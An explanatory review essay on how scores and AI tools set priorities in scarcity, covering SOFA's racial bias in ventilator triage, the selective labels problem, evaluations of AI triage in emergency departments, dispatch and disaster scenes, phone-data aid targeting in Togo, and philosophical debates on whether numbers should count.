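Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, asked whether the same SOFA score means the same risk for Black and White patients. They used records of 95,549 intensive-care patients at 118 American hospitals from 2014 and 2015. The two groups had nearly the same distribution of scores, with a median of 4 in each. But in New York's top-priority band, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of White patients. In the lowest-priority band, Black patients had 21% lower odds of death than White patients in the same hospital. In a shortage, some Black patients would therefore have waited behind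 White patients who were less likely to survive.

The kidney component seems largely responsible. It depends on creatinine, which is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function. Hermsen and colleagues add that the score treats long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans, much like sudden kidney failure. The clotting component erred in the opposite direction. Age also matters, because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average and SOFA does not account for age. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis reduced the difference but did not remove it. In St Louis, too, adding age to the score helped only slightly. There, 12.0% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death or a move to hospice, while SOFA alone predicted 13.6% and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%.

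Other intensive-care scores have similar problems. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compared SOFA with APACHE IVa and OASIS. All three overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. Discrimination, as measured by the AUC, showed no consistent pattern by ethnicity, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the overprediction.

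*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority score among 1,127 patients in two American hospitals during the pandemic. But equal scores do not rule out bias. Miller and colleagues also found equal scores, and detected bias only when they compared deaths among patients with the same score.

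Results from Covid patients are mixed on whether SOFA exaggerates Black patients' risk. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, Black patients in New Haven were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also reports higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths. That pattern would be expected if SOFA exaggerated their risk. However, Sherak and colleagues found no significant difference by race when they compared death rates at or above each score from 3 upwards. Their study included only 673 Black patients, most with low scores, so it could easily have missed a gap of one or two percentage points.

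The evidence for a modest bias in ordinary intensive care is fairly strong, but the studies are not fully independent. Those by Miller, Wunsch and Sherak and their respective colleagues all used the same database of American admissions from 2014 and 2015. It is still unclear whether the bias was as large in Covid patients.

### When a refusal proves the score right

Most of these studies used patients who received treatment, and they could not have measured accuracy otherwise. When a hospital refuses patients because of a score, its records can't show whether the score was right, because nobody sees how those patients would have fared with treatment. Statisticians call this missing data the selective labels problem.

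Suppose 200 patients need a ventilator, and a hospital follows a protocol to deny them to the 100 with high scores. Those 100 all die, though 30 would have lived with ventilators. The other 100 get ventilators, and 60 survive.

| | If everyone had a ventilator | If the hospital refuses high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with high scores | 70 die, 30 live | 100 die |
| 100 patients with low scores | 40 die, 60 live | 40 die, 60 live |
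| AUC of "high" versus "low" | 0.65 | 0.86 |

In the right-hand column, measured discrimination rises from 0.65 to 0.86 because 30 people died who could have lived. A reviewer who saw only that column would conclude that the score had worked very well, since every patient rated a poor prospect died. Leaving the refused patients out of the analysis would remove all the high scorers, and nobody could then tell whether the cut-off was in the right place.

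Even without a declared shortage, doctors who expect a patient to die may stop treatment earlier, and the death then confirms the expectation. In the records that Wunsch and colleagues used, 47% of the patients in New York's lowest group had a do-not-resuscitate order or some other limit on treatment by the time they left intensive care, compared with 22% of those in the top group. Many of these limits were surely right, and many reflected what the patient wanted. But some of the patients who died might have lived with full treatment, and a study of the score's accuracy counts their deaths as correct predictions.

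A trained model can turn this into a cycle, known as self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a model learns from past records that 70% of patients with a certain condition die. Doctors see the prediction and withdraw treatment from all these patients, who then die. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 100% risk of death. Later records can't correct the figure, because patients with the condition no longer receive treatment.

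Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital has adopted it may therefore be misleading. A patient who survives because a warning made staff hurry to her counts as a false alarm, and one who dies because a warning made staff give up counts as a correct prediction. If predictions for a group are exactly as well calibrated after adoption as before, about as many people in that group are dying as before, so acting on the predictions has not improved the group's survival. To find out whether a tool helps, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

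### Simulating a shortage that almost happened

Researchers cannot ethically run such a comparison by refusing ventilators at random. They can instead take a period when hospitals nearly ran out but still treated everyone, and work out whom a protocol would have refused. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023), using records from one New York hospital system in spring 2020. The hospital system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic, and the simulated crisis began when demand passed 95% of them, or 250. Every patient had actually received a ventilator, so the team knew which of the patients refused in the simulation had survived.

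Under New York's protocol, an average of 164 of 674 patients lost or were denied a ventilator in a simulated crisis of about 15 days, nearly all through withdrawal. In reality, 44.4% of the 164 had survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received the reallocated ventilators, so the protocol would have moved ventilators to patients with a worse chance of survival. On a simple count, about 71 of the people who lost a ventilator would have lived, while about 53 of those who gained one did. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06), so chance might explain it, but there is no sign in the data that the withdrawals saved lives.

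The trouble came mostly from blue, New York's lowest-priority group, which mixed very different patients. Nearly half of those who lost a ventilator had been on one for a week or more and had either a moderately high score or a low score that was not improving. Of these, 61% survived. Under the protocol, a lack of improvement counts as a bad sign, but Covid patients often recovered slowly, and half of those in the study spent 12 days or more on a ventilator. New York's advisers had chosen the trial periods with influenza in mind.

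Missing data made the predictions worse. Of the patients coded red on arrival, 31% lacked at least three of the six organ scores, and the simulation counted each missing score as a healthy organ. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same proportion as in the blue group.

The team then divided the blue group by current SOFA score and took ventilators from the sickest first. Under this version, 25% of those who lost or went without a ventilator would have survived, instead of 44%. But it affected more people, 188 instead of 164, because the original rules had left some ventilators with patients who soon died, which made those ventilators available anyway. The team tested this change on the same patients whose records had revealed the fault, so it still needs testing on another hospital's records.

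In May 2026, Walsh and colleagues published the larger platform whose protocols the previous section compared. It draws on the same hospital system and runs each of its eight allocation rules 10,000 times, because lotteries and random tie-breaks give a different result each time. Most of the rules are applied at 10 a.m. each day, and the crisis ends after two consecutive days with ventilators to spare. The paper describes only the method and leaves the survival results to a separate publication, so it does not show which rule would have saved the most lives.

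Those results will depend partly on both studies' assumption that everyone who is refused a ventilator dies. This is reasonable for most patients, but some would survive on other forms of oxygen or until a machine became free. The assumption therefore overstates deaths, especially under rules that refuse the most people. It also shortens the simulated crisis, since a patient who has died does not need a ventilator the next day. As a check, the 2026 platform includes runs in which only 70% or 90% of the refused patients who survived in real life die in the simulation. Even in these runs, the survivors leave the simulation and do not return to the queue, although a real hospital would still have to care for them.

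The assumption distorts the 44.4% figure much less. That figure is the share of selected patients who actually survived with a ventilator, so it avoids the error in the worked example, where deaths after refusal made the score look accurate.

### The case for an imperfect score

Despite these results, some defend using SOFA to ration ventilators because a hospital has to choose somehow and the alternatives have faults too. First come, first served ignores prognosis and favours people who can reach a hospital quickly. Doctors' unaided judgement may pick up things that a score misses, but it can vary between doctors and with fatigue. In the 2023 simulation, as many as 29 patients lost or were denied a ventilator in one day under the protocol. Walsh and colleagues accept that a good triage committee might see differences in prognosis that SOFA does not capture, but they worry that relying on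 one would strain an overstretched staff and make decisions more subjective. They argue that an objective score promotes consistency and transparency, may spare clinicians some distress, and provides a measure for accountability.

The strongest of these arguments is the one about accountability. Researchers could trace a racial bias to the kidney component and find the fault in New York's blue group because the rules were written down and anyone could apply them to old records, whereas nobody can rerun a doctor's private judgement on 40,000 past patients. But this argument only supports using a score that someone will check and correct, and many American guidelines had no plan for doing so.

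The claim that scores predict better than doctors has less support. SOFA may well predict better than a tired doctor, but the studies described here did not test this. They compared SOFA with age or other scores, not with bedside doctors' forecasts for the same patients.

A weak score is harder to justify when the alternative is a lottery. Like a score, a lottery is consistent, open and easy to check, and it spares doctors the choice. It cannot be biased against any group of people who enter it. A score's only advantage is that it predicts survival, so the case for using one depends on how well it does so. With an AUC of 0.74, as in general intensive care, SOFA can plausibly be expected to save more lives than a random draw. At 0.51, the AUC of New York's bands in St Louis, it offers almost none of that benefit and may still put Black patients at a disadvantage. At the start of a new epidemic,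 nobody knows how well a score will predict survival. A hospital system could begin to find out by comparing scores with outcomes in its first few hundred patients, provided it does so while it still has enough ventilators to treat everyone.

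## How do machines set priorities in emergency departments, ambulance dispatch and disaster relief?

On an ordinary evening, an emergency department mostly decides who waits, but a hospital with no ventilators left has to refuse somebody. Machines now help make both kinds of decision. Mistakes about who waits are easier to correct, because a nurse can move a patient up the queue if he gets worse, whereas relief money given to one family is no longer available to others.

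| Setting | Input | Model | Output | Who acts on it | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | vital signs, main complaint, history | trained risk model or language model | urgency level from 1 to 5 | triage nurse | usually only the order of a queue |
| Ambulance dispatch | the caller's words and answers | scripted questions, sometimes with speech software | priority category or alert | dispatcher | a queue, until the ambulances run out |
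| Disaster scene | breathing, bleeding, alertness | a rule applied by hand, or sensors and a Bayesian network | colour tag or list of injuries | medic | true scarcity in the first minutes |
| Cash relief | phone records, satellite images | trained poverty model | estimate of how poor someone is | payment system | true scarcity, because the budget is fixed |

### A trained model beside the triage nurse

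Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on how many tests and treatments the nurse expects the patient to need, so they reflect workload more than danger. Developers of an AI triage tool complain in ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) that the scale relies heavily on intuition and that vital signs are its only objective data.

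Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how one such tool works. It takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival. Models fitted to each hospital then estimate three probabilities:

- that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care
- that the patient will need emergency surgery
- that the hospital will admit the patient

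If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 according to the probability of admission.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold for level 2 is a 5% risk of death or intensive care. A man with an estimated risk of 6% gets level 2. If the hospital raises the threshold to 8%, he probably gets level 3, although his estimated risk has not changed. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many extra patients to prioritize in order to miss fewer dangerous cases. The nurse sees only the recommended level and a plain-language explanation, which the software bases on how much each input raised or lowered the estimated risk. She can accept the level or choose another.

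Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, compared the 180 days before three emergency departments introduced this tool with the 180 days after. The figures here come from Levin and colleagues, who reused the data from 174,648 visits. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, or by about 16 minutes after adjustment for other differences. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space.

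The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, at 22,769 before and 22,721 after. The main change was therefore among patients rated less urgent, more of whom could go to a fast-track area and leave sooner. This shortens the queue, but it is safe only if those patients were at low risk.

The study had no control group. The three departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, while the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. The additional visits may also have included more minor complaints. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. Still, the results come from real shifts, which is unusual in this field.

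Hospitals also have a financial reason to like these results. Revenue rose by $15.4 million over the two periods. Levin and colleagues estimate that this added $12.6 million to operating margin if most costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit. A manager who treats most costs as fixed has a strong incentive to move patients through quickly, so it would be sensible for someone else to check for under-triage.

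Trained models can also beat nurses at the narrower task of predicting which patients will be admitted. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, a model predicted this correctly for 85.4% of 46,912 visits, compared with 81.6% for nurses at triage. Combining the two sets of predictions did no better than the model alone. But predicting admission differs from ranking patients by urgency, since someone can need a bed that night without needing a doctor in the next five minutes.

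### Language models and the unfinished conversation

Language models can read free text and need no training on the hospital's own records, so they are easy to try. But their agreement with human raters varies widely. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports kappa values from 0.125 to 0.899 in earlier studies.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 real cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki. They measured agreement with the physicians using weighted kappa, which penalises confusing level 1 with level 5 much more than confusing level 1 with level 2. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 both scored about 0.47, which is moderate agreement, while GPT-5 in its Instant mode scored 0.18. (The abstract also gives about 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4, but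 the results section gives 0.40.) All the models tended to over-triage. Their errors in predicting admission differed more. Qwen and DeepSeek predicted too many admissions, whereas GPT-5 in its Thinking mode more often missed patients who needed admission, so switching models could change which patients a hospital fails.

The comparison used the physicians' triage levels rather than the patients' later outcomes, so some of the disagreements may have been the physicians' mistakes. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the simpler task of choosing the more urgent of two children from their clinical notes. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

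In all these tests the models received written records, but a triage nurse starts with a complaint such as "my stomach hurts" and has to find out the rest. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nurse-patient conversations, revealing each one a piece at a time. The models' weighted kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 with completed records. It was lower from the start with conversations, and it stayed flat or fell as the patient said more.

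The team then cut and rearranged the conversations to find out why. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint, made a difference, but removing later exchanges made almost none. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns. Yet the four models whose probabilities the team could inspect gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on. This would be dangerous for, say, a woman who comes in with heartburn and mentions only at the end that the pain spreads to her jaw.

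When the models could choose how long to wait before assigning a triage level, the best scored 0.295 on 50 conversations. Three clinicians, who tended to wait longer, scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same conversations. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem. Language models had written most of the conversations, including those 50, because privacy rules make real ones unavailable, but the flat pattern also appeared in 50 conversations written by clinicians. A good score on finished records therefore does not seem to be evidence that a model can do the nurse's job.

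### Chatbots that people consult at home

A consumer chatbot's advice can affect who goes to a hospital, though it does not set the order in which the hospital sees patients. OpenAI has reported that about 40 million people a day use ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 60 cases and had three physicians agree on the urgency of each. They tested the tool on 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

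The 52% figure rests on only four of the 60 cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. These were the only cases with "emergency" as the sole correct answer. They covered two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the 52% is 33 of the 64 answers about them. In the original test, the chatbot also had to choose a letter from A to D and was not allowed to ask questions.

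Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models. The under-triage rate was 17% in the original format, 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages by choosing a letter. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had advised same-day care, which the scorers grouped with care "within 24 to 48 hours". Same-day care may still be too late for someone close to respiratory failure. But because the error rate can vary this much with the format, a single percentage is a poor guide to how often real users would come to harm. The study did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so its true under-triage rate remains unknown.

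Psychiatric cases produced far fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%). Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so a user could not have relied on stated confidence to tell these answers from the correct ones. The test was also easier than real use, because each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, which few people in a crisis would write.

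Over-triage is usually the safe error for one worried person, but when millions of people ask, it can fill waiting rooms with mild cases that nurses then have to sort from the serious ones.

### Ranking emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers usually work from a script. They ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, then ask about the main problem, and the answers lead to a code that sets the priority and the type of crew. In England, ambulances should reach the most urgent calls, such as cardiac arrests, in seven minutes on average, while the least urgent may wait up to three hours. A lower priority normally means only a longer wait, but a cardiac arrest can kill within minutes, so when every ambulance is out, being ranked second may have the same effect as being refused one. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk.

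Görgens (2025), in *Which Technologies Should Be Used to Improve Prehospital Emergency Services?*, describes AI software that can pick out key words during a call, prompt the dispatcher to ask another question, or interpret for a caller who speaks little English. Other models predict where the next calls will come from, so that managers can station ambulances nearby. Görgens thinks this could help most in rural areas, where staff are short and the realistic alternative may be poor care or none.

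The best evidence is a randomised trial in Copenhagen, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), in which software listened to calls and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. For half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software had little room to help because dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests it flagged.

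For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical workers, who hoped that AI might improve triage, coordination and training. They also worried about unreliable equipment, privacy, legal exposure, extra steps and software that misses the context. According to the paper, crews most need situational awareness, meaning that each person knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A paramedic, a dispatcher and a hospital nurse each have part of that information. A tool that gives the paramedic an answer but distracts her from the patient or the radio could leave the team worse informed. The sample is small, and the workers were partly talking about tools they had not used, so the interviews are better evidence about what to design for than about how AI performs.

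### Sorting casualties by rule and by robot

After a bombing or a train crash, the scarce resource in the first minutes is the rescuers' time. A common American rule, START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), lets one rescuer sort a casualty in under a minute:

1. Anyone who can walk gets a green tag and waits.
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. If breathing starts, the tag is red, for immediate treatment. If it does not, the tag is black and the rescuer moves on.
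3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. So does one with no pulse at the wrist, or whose blood takes more than two seconds to return to a pressed fingernail.
5. So does one who cannot follow a simple command.
6. Everyone else gets a yellow tag, for delayed treatment.

Step 2 reflects true scarcity. In an ordinary emergency, a crew would try to resuscitate someone who had just stopped breathing. Under START, the rescuer moves on, because an attempt could take all the time that several other people need.

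The rule is quick but crude. *Does START triage work?* (Kahn, Schultz and colleagues, 2009) compared the tags of 148 patients from a train crash in California with their outcomes. The tags were right for 66 patients, too urgent for 79 and not urgent enough for three. So much over-triage is a serious weakness when ambulances are scarce, because the people who need them have to compete with everyone else in the red group.

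DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs the Triage Challenge to find out whether drones and ground robots could take over this first look. Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, concerns machines that make the triage decision itself. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry in the Triage Challenge. Two drones found casualties and looked for bleeding, and three four-legged robots then approached with cameras, radar and a microphone. The casualties were volunteers and mannequins, some of them hidden under debris or inside vehicles.

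Smoke, poor angles and faulty sensors leave many gaps in data on casualties. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network that fills these gaps. The network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a probability. The team had no suitable data for learning the probabilities, so three emergency medicine experts supplied rules of thumb and engineers turned them into numbers. A strong link, such as the one from a leg amputation to severe bleeding, got a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a moderate one between 0.4 and 0.6.

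A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the readings combine. Suppose 20% of casualties are bleeding severely. The robot cannot see this man's wounds, but he does not answer and his breathing is laboured. Suppose 60% of people with severe bleeding fail to answer and 50% have laboured breathing, compared with 20% for each among everyone else. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the network compares

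- severe bleeding: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.060
- no severe bleeding: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

The probability of severe bleeding rises from 20% to 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.032), or about 65%. If a camera later detects an amputated leg, the probability rises again.

The two papers report the same field results, from two runs with 20 casualties and nine possible findings per casualty. They leave out a third run because of a hardware failure. Without the network, the robots reported 55 of the 180 findings and got 25 right. With it, they reported 171 and got 96 right. The share of all findings that they got right therefore rose from 14% to 53%. The papers call this share "triage accuracy", but it does not measure how often the system would have given a casualty the right priority. The team came fourth of 11.

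Much of the gain came from the network giving answers where the sensors had given none. The robots alone reported nothing about head injuries. With the network, they reported on 19 casualties and were right about 15. The network may have inferred these answers from other signs, but if most of the casualties had no head injury, reporting "normal" every time would also have scored well. The 2026 paper compares the network only with random guessing, so it does not show which explanation is correct. For severe bleeding, a yes-or-no question, the system was right about 12 of 19 casualties.

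A medic who receives such a report needs to know which findings came from camera images and which the network inferred. That would be difficult here because the separate detection programs gave no measure of confidence. According to the 2025 paper, the network treated their labels as certain, so a false "no bleeding" could have distorted everything inferred from it.

### Choosing who gets relief money

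Togo launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020 for people who had lost income in the pandemic. At first it paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom the government identified by the occupations listed in its voter register. To expand the programme to rural areas, the government, the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers needed to find the poorest people, but they had no register of household incomes.

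Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. One model used satellite images to help find the poorest districts. The researchers then surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and trained a second model to predict poverty from phone records, such as patterns of calls, texts and mobile payments. People registered by phone, and those in the chosen districts whom the model ranked as poor enough received the money by phone. No official examined each case, so the machine was making the decisions.

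The phone model made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors, in which poor people wrongly get nothing, than the geographic rules the government had considered. It made 9% to 35% more than methods that would have needed a complete social register, which Togo did not have. These are relative changes, so if a geographic rule had missed 60 of every 100 people it was meant to reach, the phone model would have missed between 47 and 58. The model improved on what was possible in 2020 but still left out many of the poorest people.

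Later work suggests that the approach can work elsewhere, within limits. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2023), Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues tested it on an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. They found that phone data identified the poorest households nearly as well as surveys, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, GiveDirectly chose poor, badly hit areas using Google software that estimates damage from aerial photographs. It then offered people money through an app for managing food benefits, as Wired reported in *Hurricane Ian Destroyed Their Homes. Algorithms Sent Them Money* (2022).

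Phone records were much less useful for checking whether the money helped. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports on a randomised trial within Novissi. Surveys showed that recipients had better food security and mental health, but estimates from phone data did not reproduce these results. Governments therefore still need surveys to measure what such a programme achieved.

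### People who leave little data

The phone model could not rank people in rural Togo who had no phone, however poor they were. In Florida, the same was true of people who did not use the benefits app. Ambulance forecasts have a similar weakness because they are based on past calls, which don't include people who avoid calling for help. Görgens notes that such forecasts are also harder to make where few people live.

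In hospitals, tests of triage models can leave out some patients. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) compares language models on emergency patients from a Boston hospital, but only on those with every triage field filled in, including a pain score that the patient has to report. Patients who are unconscious or share no language with the nurse cannot give one. The published accuracy would then not cover such patients, who may be among those a nurse most needs help with.

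A blank field can also mean opposite things in different hospitals. In Thessaloniki, vital signs were missing mainly for patients with minor complaints, because doctors saw no need to measure them. In New York's first Covid wave, many of the ventilated patients with missing organ scores died. A model that learned from the Thessaloniki data to associate blank fields with low risk would be dangerous if used on the New York patients.

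Accuracy figures rarely reveal these gaps, because researchers calculate the figures from people who have records. In Togo, finding the missing people would take a household survey that includes homes without a phone. In a hospital, someone would have to go through the cases that the test left out.

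## Is there a right answer when not everyone can be saved?

Better data can show who is poor or who will probably survive, but not whom a government or hospital should help first. New York's protocol and the Pittsburgh-type one ranked patients A and B, who both needed the last ventilator, in opposite order because the planners had different aims. There is a good argument for each of the main aims, but each produces results that are hard to accept when a hospital follows it alone.

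### Lives, years and the worst off

The most familiar principle is to save the most lives. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) point out in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that this principle hardly needs defending if every life is valuable, and that it spares doctors from comparing one person's life with another's.

Saving the most years of life can conflict with saving the most lives. Persad and colleagues imagine a choice between one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, and three 70-year-olds, who would each live another ten. Choosing the three saves more lives, but choosing the 20-year-old saves 60 years of life instead of 30. If living longer is good, it seems odd to ignore how much longer each patient would live. But a simple total counts a year for someone who has already had 70 the same as a year for someone who has had 20.

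Another principle is to help the worst off first, which can mean treating the sickest first, as emergency departments do. This works well when everyone will be seen eventually. Persad and colleagues reject it for lasting shortages, because the sickest may gain little and because a patient who looks healthier today may be just as ill next month. It also rewards cheating. Some American transplant centres made their patients seem sicker, or temporarily made them sicker, to get them organs.

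If the worst off are instead those who have lived the least, the young get priority, which is often called the fair innings argument. Persad and colleagues deny that this is unfair discrimination, since everyone who is 65 was once 25, whereas people do not pass through each race or sex as they age. But they would not always put the youngest first. They think a 20-year-old's death is worse than a two-month-old's, because the 20-year-old has plans under way and other people have invested years in her.

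The worst off may also be people society has treated badly. According to *The role of social justice in triage revisited*, guidelines since 2020 have commonly paired saving lives with justice for vulnerable groups, as the Council of Europe did in its 2023 recommendations on shortages. The two aims can conflict, and stating both does not settle how many lives a hospital may give up for the sake of justice.

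Planners may also favour people who can help others. A nurse who recovers may save more patients, so giving her priority need not imply that her life is worth more. *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic* (Satomi, Souza and colleagues, 2020) presents a São Paulo hospital's guide, which breaks ties partly by whether the patient is a health worker treating Covid patients. The guide also allows priority for people who have joined Covid research, which rewards a past contribution. The argument about future help is more convincing for vaccines than for ventilators, since a nurse who has spent two weeks on a ventilator may not be back at work before the surge ends.

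### Should the numbers count?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that anyone has a general duty to save more lives, although that seems the least controversial of these aims. He imagined six strangers who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between the one and the five, which gives each person a 50% chance of survival.

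Taurek first supposes that David owns the drug. David surely wrongs nobody by using it to save himself. Taurek then claims that if David may put his own survival first, a friend who owns the drug may also put David's survival first. If merely liking David is enough to release the friend from a duty to save the five, that duty must have been weak. Taurek concludes that nobody has to save the larger group unless they have a special obligation to do so.

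He also rejects the idea that five deaths are simply worse than one, and asks for whom they would be worse. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. He thinks adding the losses together treats people like valuable objects in a fire, where five are worth more than one.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that David may save himself because his own life is at stake, and that a stranger with nothing to lose has no such excuse. Parfit also thought that harms can be added up. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. Taurek had said that tossing a coin shows equal concern for everyone. Parfit wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," and thought that counting people shows this concern better.

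Parfit's argument about permission is stronger, since Taurek never explains why David's special interest in his own life should pass to a third party. The dispute over adding losses is harder to settle, because someone who doubts that separate losses add up will not be persuaded by a larger total. Two papers take intermediate positions. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, holds that numbers are always relevant but only sometimes decisive. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends tossing a coin when the groups are nearly equal in size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because the fairness of an equal chance may outweigh one extra life.

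Taurek himself made an exception that is important for hospitals. He imagined a Coast Guard captain who can reach either a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people in the south. The ship belongs to the public, so the captain should follow a policy that all the islanders could have accepted beforehand. Suppose there are six islanders, and none knows in advance whether he will be among the five at one end or alone at the other. Saving the larger group gives each of them a five-in-six chance of rescue, while tossing a coin gives each a one-in-two chance. Everyone therefore has a selfish reason to prefer saving the larger group, even if they don't agree that five deaths are worse than one.

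A public hospital is much more like that captain than like a private person with a drug. But Taurek noticed that the agreement fails if most people live in the north and everyone knows it, because the southerners would be paying for a ship that would usually rescue other people. People with severe heart failure are in a similar position under the Pittsburgh-type rule, because they can see years before a pandemic that they will go last. A rule based only on the present illness is easier to defend to everyone in advance, since few people can predict how badly a new virus will affect them.

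### Leaving it to chance

In *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* (1970), the ethicist James Childress argued that doctors should decide who could benefit medically, and that patients should then be chosen from that group by lottery. He opposed committees like the one that allocated dialysis machines in Seattle in the 1960s, partly by judging candidates' social worth. The Seattle policy favoured parents and churchgoers, and Persad and colleagues quote two critics who complained that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Childress thought that comparing patients' social worth reduces a person to his social roles and damages patients' trust in their doctors.

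A lottery also stops a trivial difference between two patients from deciding which of them lives. It is quick and hard to corrupt, but it ignores large differences too. Persad and colleagues think it wrong to draw lots between someone who could gain 40 years of life and someone who could gain four months. They would use a lottery only for patients with roughly equal claims, much as New York does within each triage colour.

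Fiest and colleagues found that only ten of the 29 step-by-step protocols gave further criteria for cases that the main criteria did not settle, so under the other 19 someone would have had to improvise. Of the ten, five used fair innings and three used random selection.

Persad and colleagues propose combining most of these principles in the complete lives system. It gives people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, and infants and older people a lower one. Prognosis and the number of lives saved also count, drawing lots decides close cases, and essential workers may get priority in a public health emergency. The paper describes this as a framework and "not an algorithm", and gives no weights, so somebody would have to supply them before software could apply it. Two hospitals could therefore adopt the system in good faith and rank the same patients differently.

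### Tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt asked how societies deal with such conflicts. Bobbitt later applied their argument to the Covid-19 pandemic in *Time*. A society makes a first-order choice when it decides how many ventilators to buy, and a second-order choice when it decides who gets them. The public usually sees only the second, when a doctor turns someone away, although the shortage may result from a budget officials approved years earlier.

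Calabresi and Bobbitt held that no method of allocation can respect every value a society cares about. A lottery gives up efficiency, a market gives up equality, and a secret decision gives up honesty. A society therefore tends to use one method until people can no longer bear what it exposes, then changes to another. After the Seattle committee, for example, Congress ended the rationing of dialysis by changing the first-order choice, which is how much treatment to provide. From 1973 it paid for treatment for everyone with life-threatening kidney disease. The New York Review of Books later put the cost at $3 billion a year for 150,000 patients, or about $20,000 each. Nobody had to judge a patient's worth any more, but the money could not be spent on other things.

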